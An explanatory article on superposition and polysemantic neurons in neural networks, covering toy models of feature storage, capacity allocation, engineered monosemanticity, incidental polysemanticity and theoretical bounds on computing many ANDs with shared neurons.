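# Is superposition computationally necessary, and does that make single-purpose components costly?

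## What are superposition and single-purpose components, and what is the argument?

In neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "this text is inside a quoted string" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". Superposition matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. That work would be much easier if every component, whether a neuron or a larger block of the network, were single-purpose, or monosemantic, meaning that it served only one feature. In practice many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they serve several unrelated features, and superposition is the leading explanation.

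In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues made the best-known argument that building networks from single-purpose components would make them much worse. They also pointed out where the argument might fail.

### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The usual function in this literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of *m* neurons produces *m* activations for each input, and we can treat them as a vector, an arrow in *m*-dimensional space. The number *m* is the layer's width.

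Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and its coordinates are called channels. Each layer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between them contain the neurons.

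The common working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the features have values *f*₁, *f*₂, …, the activation vector is *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. A neuron with one clear meaning is the special case where a feature's direction runs along that neuron's axis. There is some reason to expect this in an MLP, because the activation function acts on each axis separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the matrices that read from it, and get exactly the same outputs.

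"Feature" is the least well-defined term in this argument. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, which is roughly that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. They added that they were not strongly attached to this definition. Any count of features is therefore imprecise too.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

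The simplest way to read a feature off the vector *h* is to take the dot product of *h* with the feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular to each other, this recovers every feature exactly, up to scale. But a space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. With more than *m* features, at least two directions are not perpendicular, so a reading of one feature picks up some of the other, an error called interference.

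A neuron can respond to two features without the network being in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two neurons and two features. Feature A starts along the first neuron's axis and feature B along the second's. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71). Ignoring the activation function, the first neuron's activation is then 0.71A − 0.71B and the second's is 0.71A + 0.71B. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, and multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives exactly A. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, so they are not in superposition.

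Lawrence Chan's 2024 post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes the general point that researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. He gives another example, a network that multiplies two numbers *x* and *y*. Since *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, a natural method with one layer of ReLU neurons is to approximate each square with straight-line segments and subtract. The neurons then respond to both *x* and *y*, although the problem has only two dimensions. A network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that serve several features, but finding such neurons does not show that features outnumber neurons.

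Chan cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. This is good evidence that few neurons have a simple description, but rather weak evidence about why. It may also make neurons look like a worse basis for interpretation than they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

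### Three places where sharing can occur

The plainest case is storage. A layer holds the values of many features for later layers to use, and the features share directions.

When a network computes new nonlinear functions of its features, the limited resource is neurons, each of which applies a ReLU. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than there are neurons. A neuron applies its ReLU to the sum of its inputs. If *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, two separate neurons output 1 and 0, but one neuron that receives both outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the information that *x* was present is lost unless another neuron also carries it. So a layer's capacity to store features does not determine its capacity to compute on them. Shi and colleagues note that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family must be wider than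 a layer that only stores the answers.

Sharing can also occur in the connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition and think people tend to overlook it. Suppose that one layer writes feature *j* into the residual stream along *w*ⱼ and a later layer reads feature *i* along *v*ᵢ. The direct effect of *j* on *i* is the dot product of the two directions, called a virtual weight. It comes from multiplying the layers' matrices and is not stored separately. With 10,000 features on each side and a stream of 1,000 channels, there are 100 million virtual weights but only 20 million stored numbers to determine them, so the network cannot set them all independently. Some virtual weights are large only because the connections share a narrow space, and those that are also useless or harmful are called interference weights.

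*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes examples in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 256 residual channels and 2.9 million parameters, which unfold into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Even with perfect knowledge of the features, someone who read only the weights might mistake this connection for part of a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

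### Sparse activations, sparse circuits, sparse weights

Both sides of the debate use the word "sparse", but with different meanings. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and describes how rarely a feature is present. The other meanings concern the network, and Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes them in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each unit is active only occasionally, so few are active on any one input. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most entries in the weight matrices are exactly zero.

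A network can have sparse activity without sparse weights. A neuron may fire on only one input in a thousand and still have a nonzero weight to every channel in the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts model has sparse activity by design, because it divides its neurons into blocks (experts) and runs only a few of them for each token. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, count it as weight-dense because almost none of its weights are zero.

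Gao writes that weight sparsity does produce circuit sparsity if the model's neurons and residual channels are taken to be its features. This condition matters because when a feature is spread over several channels, a few links between channels can still produce many links between features. When the condition holds, the interactions are certain to be sparse, and there are no interference weights to filter out. Gao also says that such models are very expensive to train.

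### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against single-purpose components runs as follows.

1. The features that would be useful to a network outnumber its dimensions.
2. Features that are rarely present can share dimensions at little cost.
3. The same is true of computing with features, and not only of storing them.
4. So a design that gives each component one purpose loses capability at equal size.

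The first premise is about both the world and networks. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, whose names must appear far less than once in a million tokens. There are many such facts, but a model need not represent every feature in the world. Chan imagines an environment with ten million features and a 10,000-dimensional model that represents only ten. The number of features also depends on how one counts them. In his example of a library, books come in three genres and four languages. One can describe them with two features (genre and language) or with seven yes-or-no features (such as "is it fantasy?" and "is it in Hindi?"). The theory of superposition assumes the longer list.

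The claim that features can share dimensions with little error has the strongest mathematical support. In the smallest case, Shi and colleagues take two features, each independently present (value 1) with probability *p*, and one dimension to store them. A dedicated design stores the first feature and always reports the second as absent, so its expected squared error is *p*. A shared design stores the difference *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the design misses both, so its expected error is 2*p*². If each feature is present one time in a hundred, sharing reduces the error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002, and it has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. The ReLU is essential because the best purely linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature,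 however rare the features are.

A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network cannot use all of these directions, because the more features it represents, the more are present at once. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of *n* features is present with probability *p*, the width (the number of dimensions) must grow at least in proportion to *n* · *p* · log(1/*p*). The maximum number of features is therefore proportional to width, with a multiplier that increases as features get rarer. Reducing *p* from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand increases the multiplier about fiftyfold.

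All of this arithmetic assumes that features occur independently, but real features don't. For example, "Python code" and "inside a quoted string" often occur together, so they would be a poor pair to share one dimension. A network can partly avoid this problem by sharing dimensions between features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues often found that features that occur together took perpendicular directions in their toy networks.

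The claim that networks can compute in superposition needs separate evidence from the claim that they can store features that way, because a ReLU can destroy information that a stored vector would have kept. Elhage and colleagues gave a first demonstration with small networks that compute absolute values. Computing these exactly takes two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but networks with 40 neurons and 100 sufficiently rare features learned useful approximations by using the same neurons for several features.

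If all three premises hold, then a network of *n* neurons in superposition probably performs like a monosemantic network with several times as many neurons, as Elhage and colleagues concluded.

The sparse-weights reply, which builds on work by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, is that circuits can become simple even if features still overlap in the activations, provided that most weights are zero and each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. A designer can then add the extra neurons that single-purpose components require without increasing the number of nonzero weights.

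### What "necessary" and "costly" can mean

People who call superposition necessary may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that the task is impossible without superposition. For a layer of fixed width, this can follow from geometry, since more than *m* directions in *m* dimensions have to overlap. The claim is much more ambitious when it covers networks of every size.

A weaker claim is that, among networks with the same number of neurons, the best one shares neurons between features. Shi and colleagues define a measure of this for storage, the "superposition benefit". It is the reconstruction error of the best code with perpendicular directions minus the error of the code in question, at the same width and with the same class of decoder. A positive value means that the code with overlapping directions has the lower error.

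One may also mean that sharing is better at fixed compute, where both designs are allowed the same number of arithmetic operations per input. Sharing could be better at fixed width but worse at fixed compute. Elhage and colleagues think the fixed-compute comparison matters most, because operations ultimately limit a model and neurons matter only to the extent that they use operations.

Finding superposition in a trained network does not establish any of these claims. *Superposition without compression*, a forum post, argues that a network with spare capacity may still end up entangled, because entangled solutions with low error vastly outnumber disentangled ones. If so, training produces some of the sharing in real models even though the computation doesn't require it.

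"Equal size" in the argument's conclusion is just as ambiguous. It can refer to width, stored weights (all the entries that the model has to keep in memory), nonzero weights, or compute. People often treat these four measures as one because they rise and fall together in an ordinary dense layer, but in other designs some can grow while others stay the same. Two alternatives to a layer that connects 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons illustrate this. One has ten times the channels and ten times the neurons, but only one weight in a hundred is nonzero. The other is a mixture of 100 experts, each a copy of the original layer, of which one runs per token.

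| | Dense layer | Wide layer, sparse weights | 100 experts, one in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (neurons) | 4,000 | 40,000 | 400,000, of which 4,000 run |
| Stored weights | 4 million | 400 million, or 4 million plus a record of their positions | 400 million |
| Nonzero weights | 4 million | 4 million | 400 million |
| Multiplications per token | 4 million | 4 million if the hardware skips zeros, 400 million if it does not | 4 million, plus the choice of expert |

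The original argument is about networks of a fixed width, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues widen their models while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, so a network can have many more neurons and still count as the same size.

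## What does forbidding superposition cost in a toy model?

The effect of forbidding superposition is easiest to measure in a network so small that its designer knows every feature. Elhage and colleagues built such a network to test whether rare features can share dimensions with little loss. They fixed the number of dimensions, varied how rare the features were, and looked at how training allocated the dimensions. Because width was the scarce resource in these experiments, the results don't show how much compute or how many nonzero weights single-purpose components need.

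### The model

An input is a list of *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The features are independent.

A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is smaller than *n*, compresses the input into a vector *h* = *Wx*. Column *i* of the matrix is *w*ᵢ, the direction of feature *i*. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with each *w*ᵢ and adds a bias *b*ᵢ. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions, which differ only in the last step:

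- linear version: *x*′ = *W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*
- ReLU version: *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average of this weighted squared error:

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The weight *I*ᵢ is the feature's importance, included because some features matter more than others to a real network's task. If the network doesn't represent a feature, the bias can supply the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess. If it does, a slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU turns small false readings into zero.

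The network only has to reproduce its input, so the model tests how well features can be stored. It doesn't show whether computing on many features requires shared neurons. The loss also penalizes the network whenever its output indicates a feature that is absent, and the choice of loss can change what small networks learn to compute.

In the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear version learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however rare the features were. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, it represented more than five of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features were the first to share a dimension, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and more complicated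 arrangements appeared as features became rarer still. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

### Why the ReLU matters

Representing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference with the others. In a linear network, the interference always cancels the reduction. Shi and colleagues give a bound for *n* uncorrelated features that each have variance σ². With any directions in *m* dimensions and any linear readout, the total squared error is at least σ²(*n* − *m*). A network that gives *m* features their own dimensions and outputs the average for all the others has exactly this error, so overlapping directions can't improve on it.

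In a linear network, features interfere even when they are so rare that only one is present at a time. That feature causes a false reading of every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. A ReLU removes some of these false readings. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, one feature produces a negative reading of the other, and the ReLU turns it into zero.

Shi and colleagues represent three features in two dimensions using directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only one feature is present, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three values without error. But if all three features are present with equal values, their directions add up to the zero vector, and no readout can distinguish this input from an empty one.

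The remaining errors in such an arrangement come from features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by splitting the expected loss by the number of features present. As features get rarer, inputs with several features contribute less to the loss, and inputs with one or none dominate it.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example of two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature independently has value 1 with probability *p* and is otherwise absent. The dedicated design always outputs 0 for the second feature, so its expected error is *p*. The shared design, with opposite directions and a ReLU readout, fails only when both features are present, so its expected error is 2*p*². This is lower than the dedicated design's error when *p* is between 0 and 1/2.

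Shi and colleagues point out that a dedicated design does better by reporting the second feature's mean, *p*, than by reporting the feature as absent. This reduces the expected error to *p*(1 − *p*). The table includes both versions.

| Probability *p* | Dedicated, second feature reported absent | Dedicated, second feature reported at its mean | Opposite directions with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
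| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Sharing still reduces the error fivefold at *p* = 0.1 compared with the simple dedicated design. Its advantage ends at *p* = 0.5 against that design and at *p* = 1/3 against the better dedicated design. For rare features, it hardly matters which dedicated design is the baseline.

The crossing point also depends on the values that features take. In the data used by Elhage and colleagues, a present feature has a random value between 0 and 1, so dropping it gives an expected error of *p*/3. If both features are present in the shared design, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected error of *p*²/3. Sharing then has the lower error for every *p* below 1, or below 4/7 if the dedicated design reports the mean of the feature it drops. One half is therefore not a general threshold,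 but in these cases the advantage of sharing over dropping a feature grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose both features have the value 1 when present, as before, and the second is *r* times as important as the first, with *r* at most 1. Dropping the second gives an expected loss of *rp*, and sharing gives (1 + *r*)*p*², so sharing is better when *p* is below *r*/(1 + *r*). This is again one half when the features are equally important. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when each feature is present less than about 9 per cent of the time.

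Both losses change smoothly with *p*, but the best design switches abruptly where they cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the rarity of both. At each setting, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The results fell into regions with sharp borders, in which the second feature had the dimension to itself, shared it with the first or was absent.

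This comparison leaves out a design in which both features share the same direction. Shi and colleagues recount an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original work, for the same network without a bias. When both features are common and important, the network can give each a weight of about 0.71 in the shared direction. It then outputs the average of the two values for both features. The features overlap completely, but this isn't a useful way to store them because the output doesn't distinguish one from the other.

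The dimensions in these experiments have no activation function, so they aren't neurons in the ordinary sense. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons. It had single-purpose neurons when features were common enough. When each feature was present 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the network represented eight features, and every neuron responded to more than one. At 4 per cent or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the network could represent all ten features.

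### A whole dimension, a share or nothing

With more than two features, we need a way to say how much of a dimension each one gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator is the same term plus the squared overlap with every other feature. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the two are equal and the capacity is 1. Two features with opposite directions of length 1 each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The three features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0.

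The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so we can treat them as shares of a fixed total. For example, three features with a capacity of ⅔ each use up exactly two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "dimensionality". When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average was often close to ½, because arranging features in pairs pointing in opposite directions worked best over a wide range of sparsity. They also found features at ⅔, ¾ and other fractions that match regular geometric shapes, but they suspect that this neatness is partly specific to the toy model.

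Scherlis and colleagues explain the allocation by treating capacity as a fixed total divided among features. Suppose that more capacity for a feature never increases the loss. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another can't reduce the loss, so the same small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for each of them. A feature gets a whole dimension if that increase would still reduce the loss by more than λ when the feature already has nearly a whole dimension. It gets nothing if even the first such increase would reduce the loss by less than λ. The remaining features each get a fraction of a dimension.

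This requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. If returns increase instead, it's always better to finish representing one feature before starting another, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Forbidding superposition would then not hurt performance, since the best network doesn't use it.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute the weighted sum of squares *y* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Its neurons square their inputs, which makes the mathematics tractable. There are fewer neurons than features, so the network has to approximate. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

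(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The first term penalises the network for giving a feature too much or too little weight, and the second penalises interference. *k* is the average of *x*⁴, called the kurtosis, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A larger *k* increases the penalty for neglecting a feature relative to the penalty for interference. When *k* is 3 or less, the best network gives every feature a whole dimension or none. When *k* is above 3, features with an importance between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ get part of a dimension.

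The width of this middle band depends on how rare the features are. A feature that is nonzero with probability *p*, and then equally likely to be 1/√*p* or −1/√*p*, has variance 1 and kurtosis 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.1 the kurtosis is 10, and the band runs from about 0.22λ to λ. At *p* = 0.01 it runs from about 0.02λ to λ, so a feature with about one-fiftieth of the importance needed for a whole dimension can still be worth representing. The band narrows as *p* rises and disappears at *p* = 1/3.

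A ban on sharing dimensions mainly affects the less important features, because the most important ones would get their own dimensions anyway. The ban barely hurts performance on a task with a few important features and little else, but hurts it a lot when there are many rare, moderately useful features. Language seems closer to the second case, though the toy model can't establish that.

The budget argument is quite general, because it requires only that extra capacity never hurts and that the network can realise any allocation within the limits. The threshold at a kurtosis of 3 applies much more narrowly, because it depends on independent features, squared activations and a single number as output. A network that must compute many separate results faces other limits. We also can't calculate capacity for a trained language model without first knowing its features.

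### Single-purpose neurons without a higher loss

The experiments so far give the network too few dimensions and let it divide them up. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) separated the number of neurons from the number of dimensions and found that mixed neurons are often avoidable.

The main task starts with 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight on average. A fixed random matrix compresses them into 64 dimensions. The network receives the compressed vector, passes it through a layer of ReLU neurons and has to output all 512 original values. The features therefore overlap in the input whatever the network does, and the experiment tests whether the neurons that separate them need to be mixed.

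To measure this, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. They divided a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network trained at the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that responded almost entirely to one feature. In other networks with the same loss, most neurons fired for most features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively think these are separate local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights can't improve.

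The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to steer training by starting every bias near −1, so that no neuron fired at first. They then let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned off this shrinking for the second half of training so it couldn't distort the final solution. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

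A negative bias helps because weak evidence for a feature is usually interference. In one network, a feature needed a strength of about 0.4 before its neuron responded. When features were a quarter as common, this threshold fell to about 0.3, because a weak signal was then more likely to be real. Some features had a second neuron that improved accuracy at high strengths, so the extra neurons weren't just copies.

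Even these networks weren't entirely single-purpose. Each kept 65 mixed neurons, about one for each of the 64 input dimensions, and the number changed with the input dimension when Jermyn and colleagues varied it. Together, these neurons corrected the outputs for all 512 features by raising each one slightly, in proportion to its feature's strength.

The results change when neurons are scarce. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks with the usual starting biases and with negative ones:

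| Neurons, for 512 features | Effect of the more monosemantic solution on loss |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher loss |
| More than 512 | Lower loss |

Jermyn and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that mixed neurons compensate for having too few neurons. Their claim that monosemanticity doesn't hurt performance, even with fewer neurons than features, fits the first row better than the second. But the penalty in the second row is still smaller than the original argument would suggest.

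Going from 512 neurons to 1,024 doubles the layer's weights and multiplications from about 295,000 to 590,000, because each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this increase by making the layers wider and removing connections at random before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better at the same compute. The compression spreads each feature over all 64 input dimensions, so a neuron connected to only a random few of them can't easily distinguish its feature from the others. The result with random removal may not apply to methods that choose connections during training.

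Jermyn and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, the network had to write its features into a different set of 64 dimensions, which is closer to what an MLP layer does in a transformer. Negative biases again produced roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. In the other, the network had to compute absolute values, and the more monosemantic solutions had lower loss, although they were harder to reach. That network had four neurons per feature (2,048 in total), and computing an absolute value exactly takes only two. So giving each feature its own neurons can work well for a computation when there are enough neurons.

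In the original toy model, Elhage and colleagues found more mixed neurons as features became rarer. Jermyn and colleagues instead found more as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons once inputs contained about 128 features on average. The two findings are compatible. In the original model, rare features can share a dimension with little error. In Jermyn and colleagues' model, the features already overlap before they reach the neurons, and when many are present at once, no single neuron can isolate one of them.

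Later evidence on how monosemanticity relates to performance is mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and model capacity rose together, and describes the question as unsettled.

The experiments by Jermyn and colleagues weaken the argument that because networks have mixed neurons, they must need them. They don't show that a language model could use single-purpose neurons without drawbacks, because the clearest results require at least as many neurons as features. The toy task has exactly 512 features, and the designer knows them all. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and if it has far more features than neurons, giving each feature its own neuron could require an enormous increase in width.

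### Mixed neurons where there is room for every feature

Training can also produce mixed neurons by accident, even when there are enough neurons to represent every feature separately. Lecomte and colleagues show this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and call it incidental polysemanticity.

Their network resembles the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, and training adds a penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest. With *m* neurons, the chance that two given features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron is 1/*m*.

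When two features share a neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, each produces a false reading of the other, and training separates them. If they push in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the false reading. Since the features never occur together in the training data, sharing the neuron then doesn't increase the loss, and they stay together. About half of all collisions are harmless in this way. There are about *n*²/2 pairs among *n* features, so we expect roughly *n*²/4*m* mixed neurons.

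Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this estimate, which predicts about 64 mixed neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest. Reducing the expected number to one by adding neurons alone would take more than 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. But the sharing isn't necessary at any of these widths, because a solution with a separate neuron for every feature has the same loss, and a different random start could lead to it. Shi and colleagues add that noise can also preserve such accidental sharing.

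The weak point of this result is its assumption that features never occur together. If two features on one neuron are sometimes both present, they cancel, and this pushes training to separate them. The push is weak when the features rarely coincide. Two independent features that are each present in one input in 100 occur together in only one in 10,000. Because such overlaps are rare, sharing a neuron adds little error when neurons are scarce, but the sharing is also slow to disappear when neurons are plentiful.

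## Does computing on many features require neurons to be shared?

Most of the toy networks so far only had to reproduce their inputs. A useful network also has to combine features into new ones, for example to detect that a passage is both Python code and inside a quoted string. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that did some of this with shared neurons, but we can't infer from a few trained examples how the number of neurons must grow with the number of functions. We can work this out using complexity theory, at least for simple logical functions.

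### Why computing is harder than storing

Shi and colleagues report that when at most *k* features are present at once, one fixed linear readout can recover every stored feature to a chosen accuracy if the width grows in proportion to *k*² times the logarithm of the number of features. With *k* fixed, the number of features that can be stored therefore grows exponentially with width. The compressed-sensing bound given earlier allows fewer features because it fixes how often each feature is present, so adding features also increases the number present at once.

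However, storing features does not produce new ones. Suppose *x* and *y* represent two features, and each is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The function "*x* AND *y*" is 1 only if both are 1. No linear readout computes it exactly, because a weighted sum that gives 0 when neither feature is present and 0 when either is present alone must also give 0 when both are present. The best linear readout, *x*/2 + *y*/2 − 1/4, is wrong by 1/4 in all four cases. A single ReLU neuron computes AND exactly as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1).

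Computing ANDs requires a nonlinearity somewhere, but they can share neurons if small errors are acceptable. If later layers had to read every AND exactly with a linear map, 10,000 ANDs of different pairs would need at least 10,000 neurons. This is because the activations of *d* neurons, together with a constant, have at most *d* + 1 linearly independent linear combinations, and the ANDs are linearly independent of each other and of the constant.

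### The AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far neurons can be shared. Their network has *d* neurons and receives *m* yes-or-no features, of which at most *s* are present on any input. It has to compute the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a network of single-purpose neurons needs 499,500 of them.

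Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if the dot product of some readout vector with the neurons' activations is within a small error ε of the right answer on every allowed input. A weaker standard would require only that some threshold separate the inputs where a feature is present from those where it is absent. But they show that if the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small, there are cases where no further MLP layer, however wide, makes the AND of two such features separable.

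In the construction, each neuron receives a small random subset of the inputs. Each input connects to a given neuron with probability log²*m*/√*d*. Each connection has weight 1 and each neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is present, 1 if two are present, 2 if three are present, and so on. A later layer reads off "A AND B" by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that receive both A and B.

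An example with invented numbers shows why the average is nearly right. With 1,000 inputs, 40,000 neurons and a connection probability of 1/20, each neuron connects to about 50 inputs, any two inputs share about 100 neurons, and any three share about five.

- If A and B are both present, all 100 of their common neurons output at least 1. If C is present too, about five of them output 2, and the average is 1.05 instead of 1.
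- If A and C are present but B is not, only the five neurons that also read C fire, and the average is 0.05 instead of 0.
- If C and D are present but A and B are not, a neuron has to read all four inputs to cause an error. On average there is only a quarter of such a neuron, so the expected error is 0.0025.

These are typical errors, and some combinations will share more neurons by chance. Hänni and colleagues chose the connection probability so that, with high probability, every pair's error stays within ε. The number of neurons required grows as log⁸*m*/ε², which is much smaller than the number of pairs for large *m*.

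But *m* has to be very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸*m* (base 2) is about 25 billion for a million inputs, compared with 500 billion pairs. For 1,000 inputs it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times the number of pairs. The theorem establishes a growth rate but gives no usable estimate for a network of realistic size.

In the example, 95 per cent of the possible input weights in the random wiring are zero, so sharing neurons between computed features doesn't require dense weights. Compared with using one neuron per pair, sharing here reduces the number of neurons twelvefold, to 40,000, but roughly doubles the number of nonzero input weights, from 999,000 to about 2 million.

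### Inputs in superposition and deeper circuits

The example assumes that each input feature arrives on its own channel, but in a transformer the features would usually overlap already. Hänni and colleagues handle this by first estimating each feature from its direction and then applying the same random wiring to the estimates. Both steps are linear, so a single matrix can perform them. The number of neurons needed rises to about √*m*, up to logarithmic factors, because every neuron also picks up interference from its inputs. The stored weights are also no longer sparse. Each neuron reads a sum of many feature directions, and if those directions spread over all the channels, almost every entry of the combined matrix is nonzero.

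When a network computes on its own results, errors pass from layer to layer and can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It gives every feature a new random code, which is a small set of neurons, each with a sign of +1 or −1. The layer reads each feature along its old direction and adds the reading, with the right sign, to the neurons in its code. Without errors, every neuron would hold a whole number. The layer rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of several ReLUs, and this removes any error smaller than a third. Rounding can give the wrong value if three or more present features share a neuron, but this is rare when few features are present.

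The paper's figure of about *m*^(2/3) neurons comes from this rounding step. With *d* neurons and a fixed number of features present, reading one feature gives an error of about 1/√*d*. Each neuron in the correction layer adds up the readings of about *m*/√*d* features. The errors have random signs, so their sum is roughly √(*m*/√*d*) × 1/√*d*, or √*m*/*d*^(3/4). Rounding removes this error only if *d* is larger than about *m*^(2/3). For a million features, this means 10,000 neurons if constants and logarithms are set to one, compared with 1,000 for a single layer without correction.

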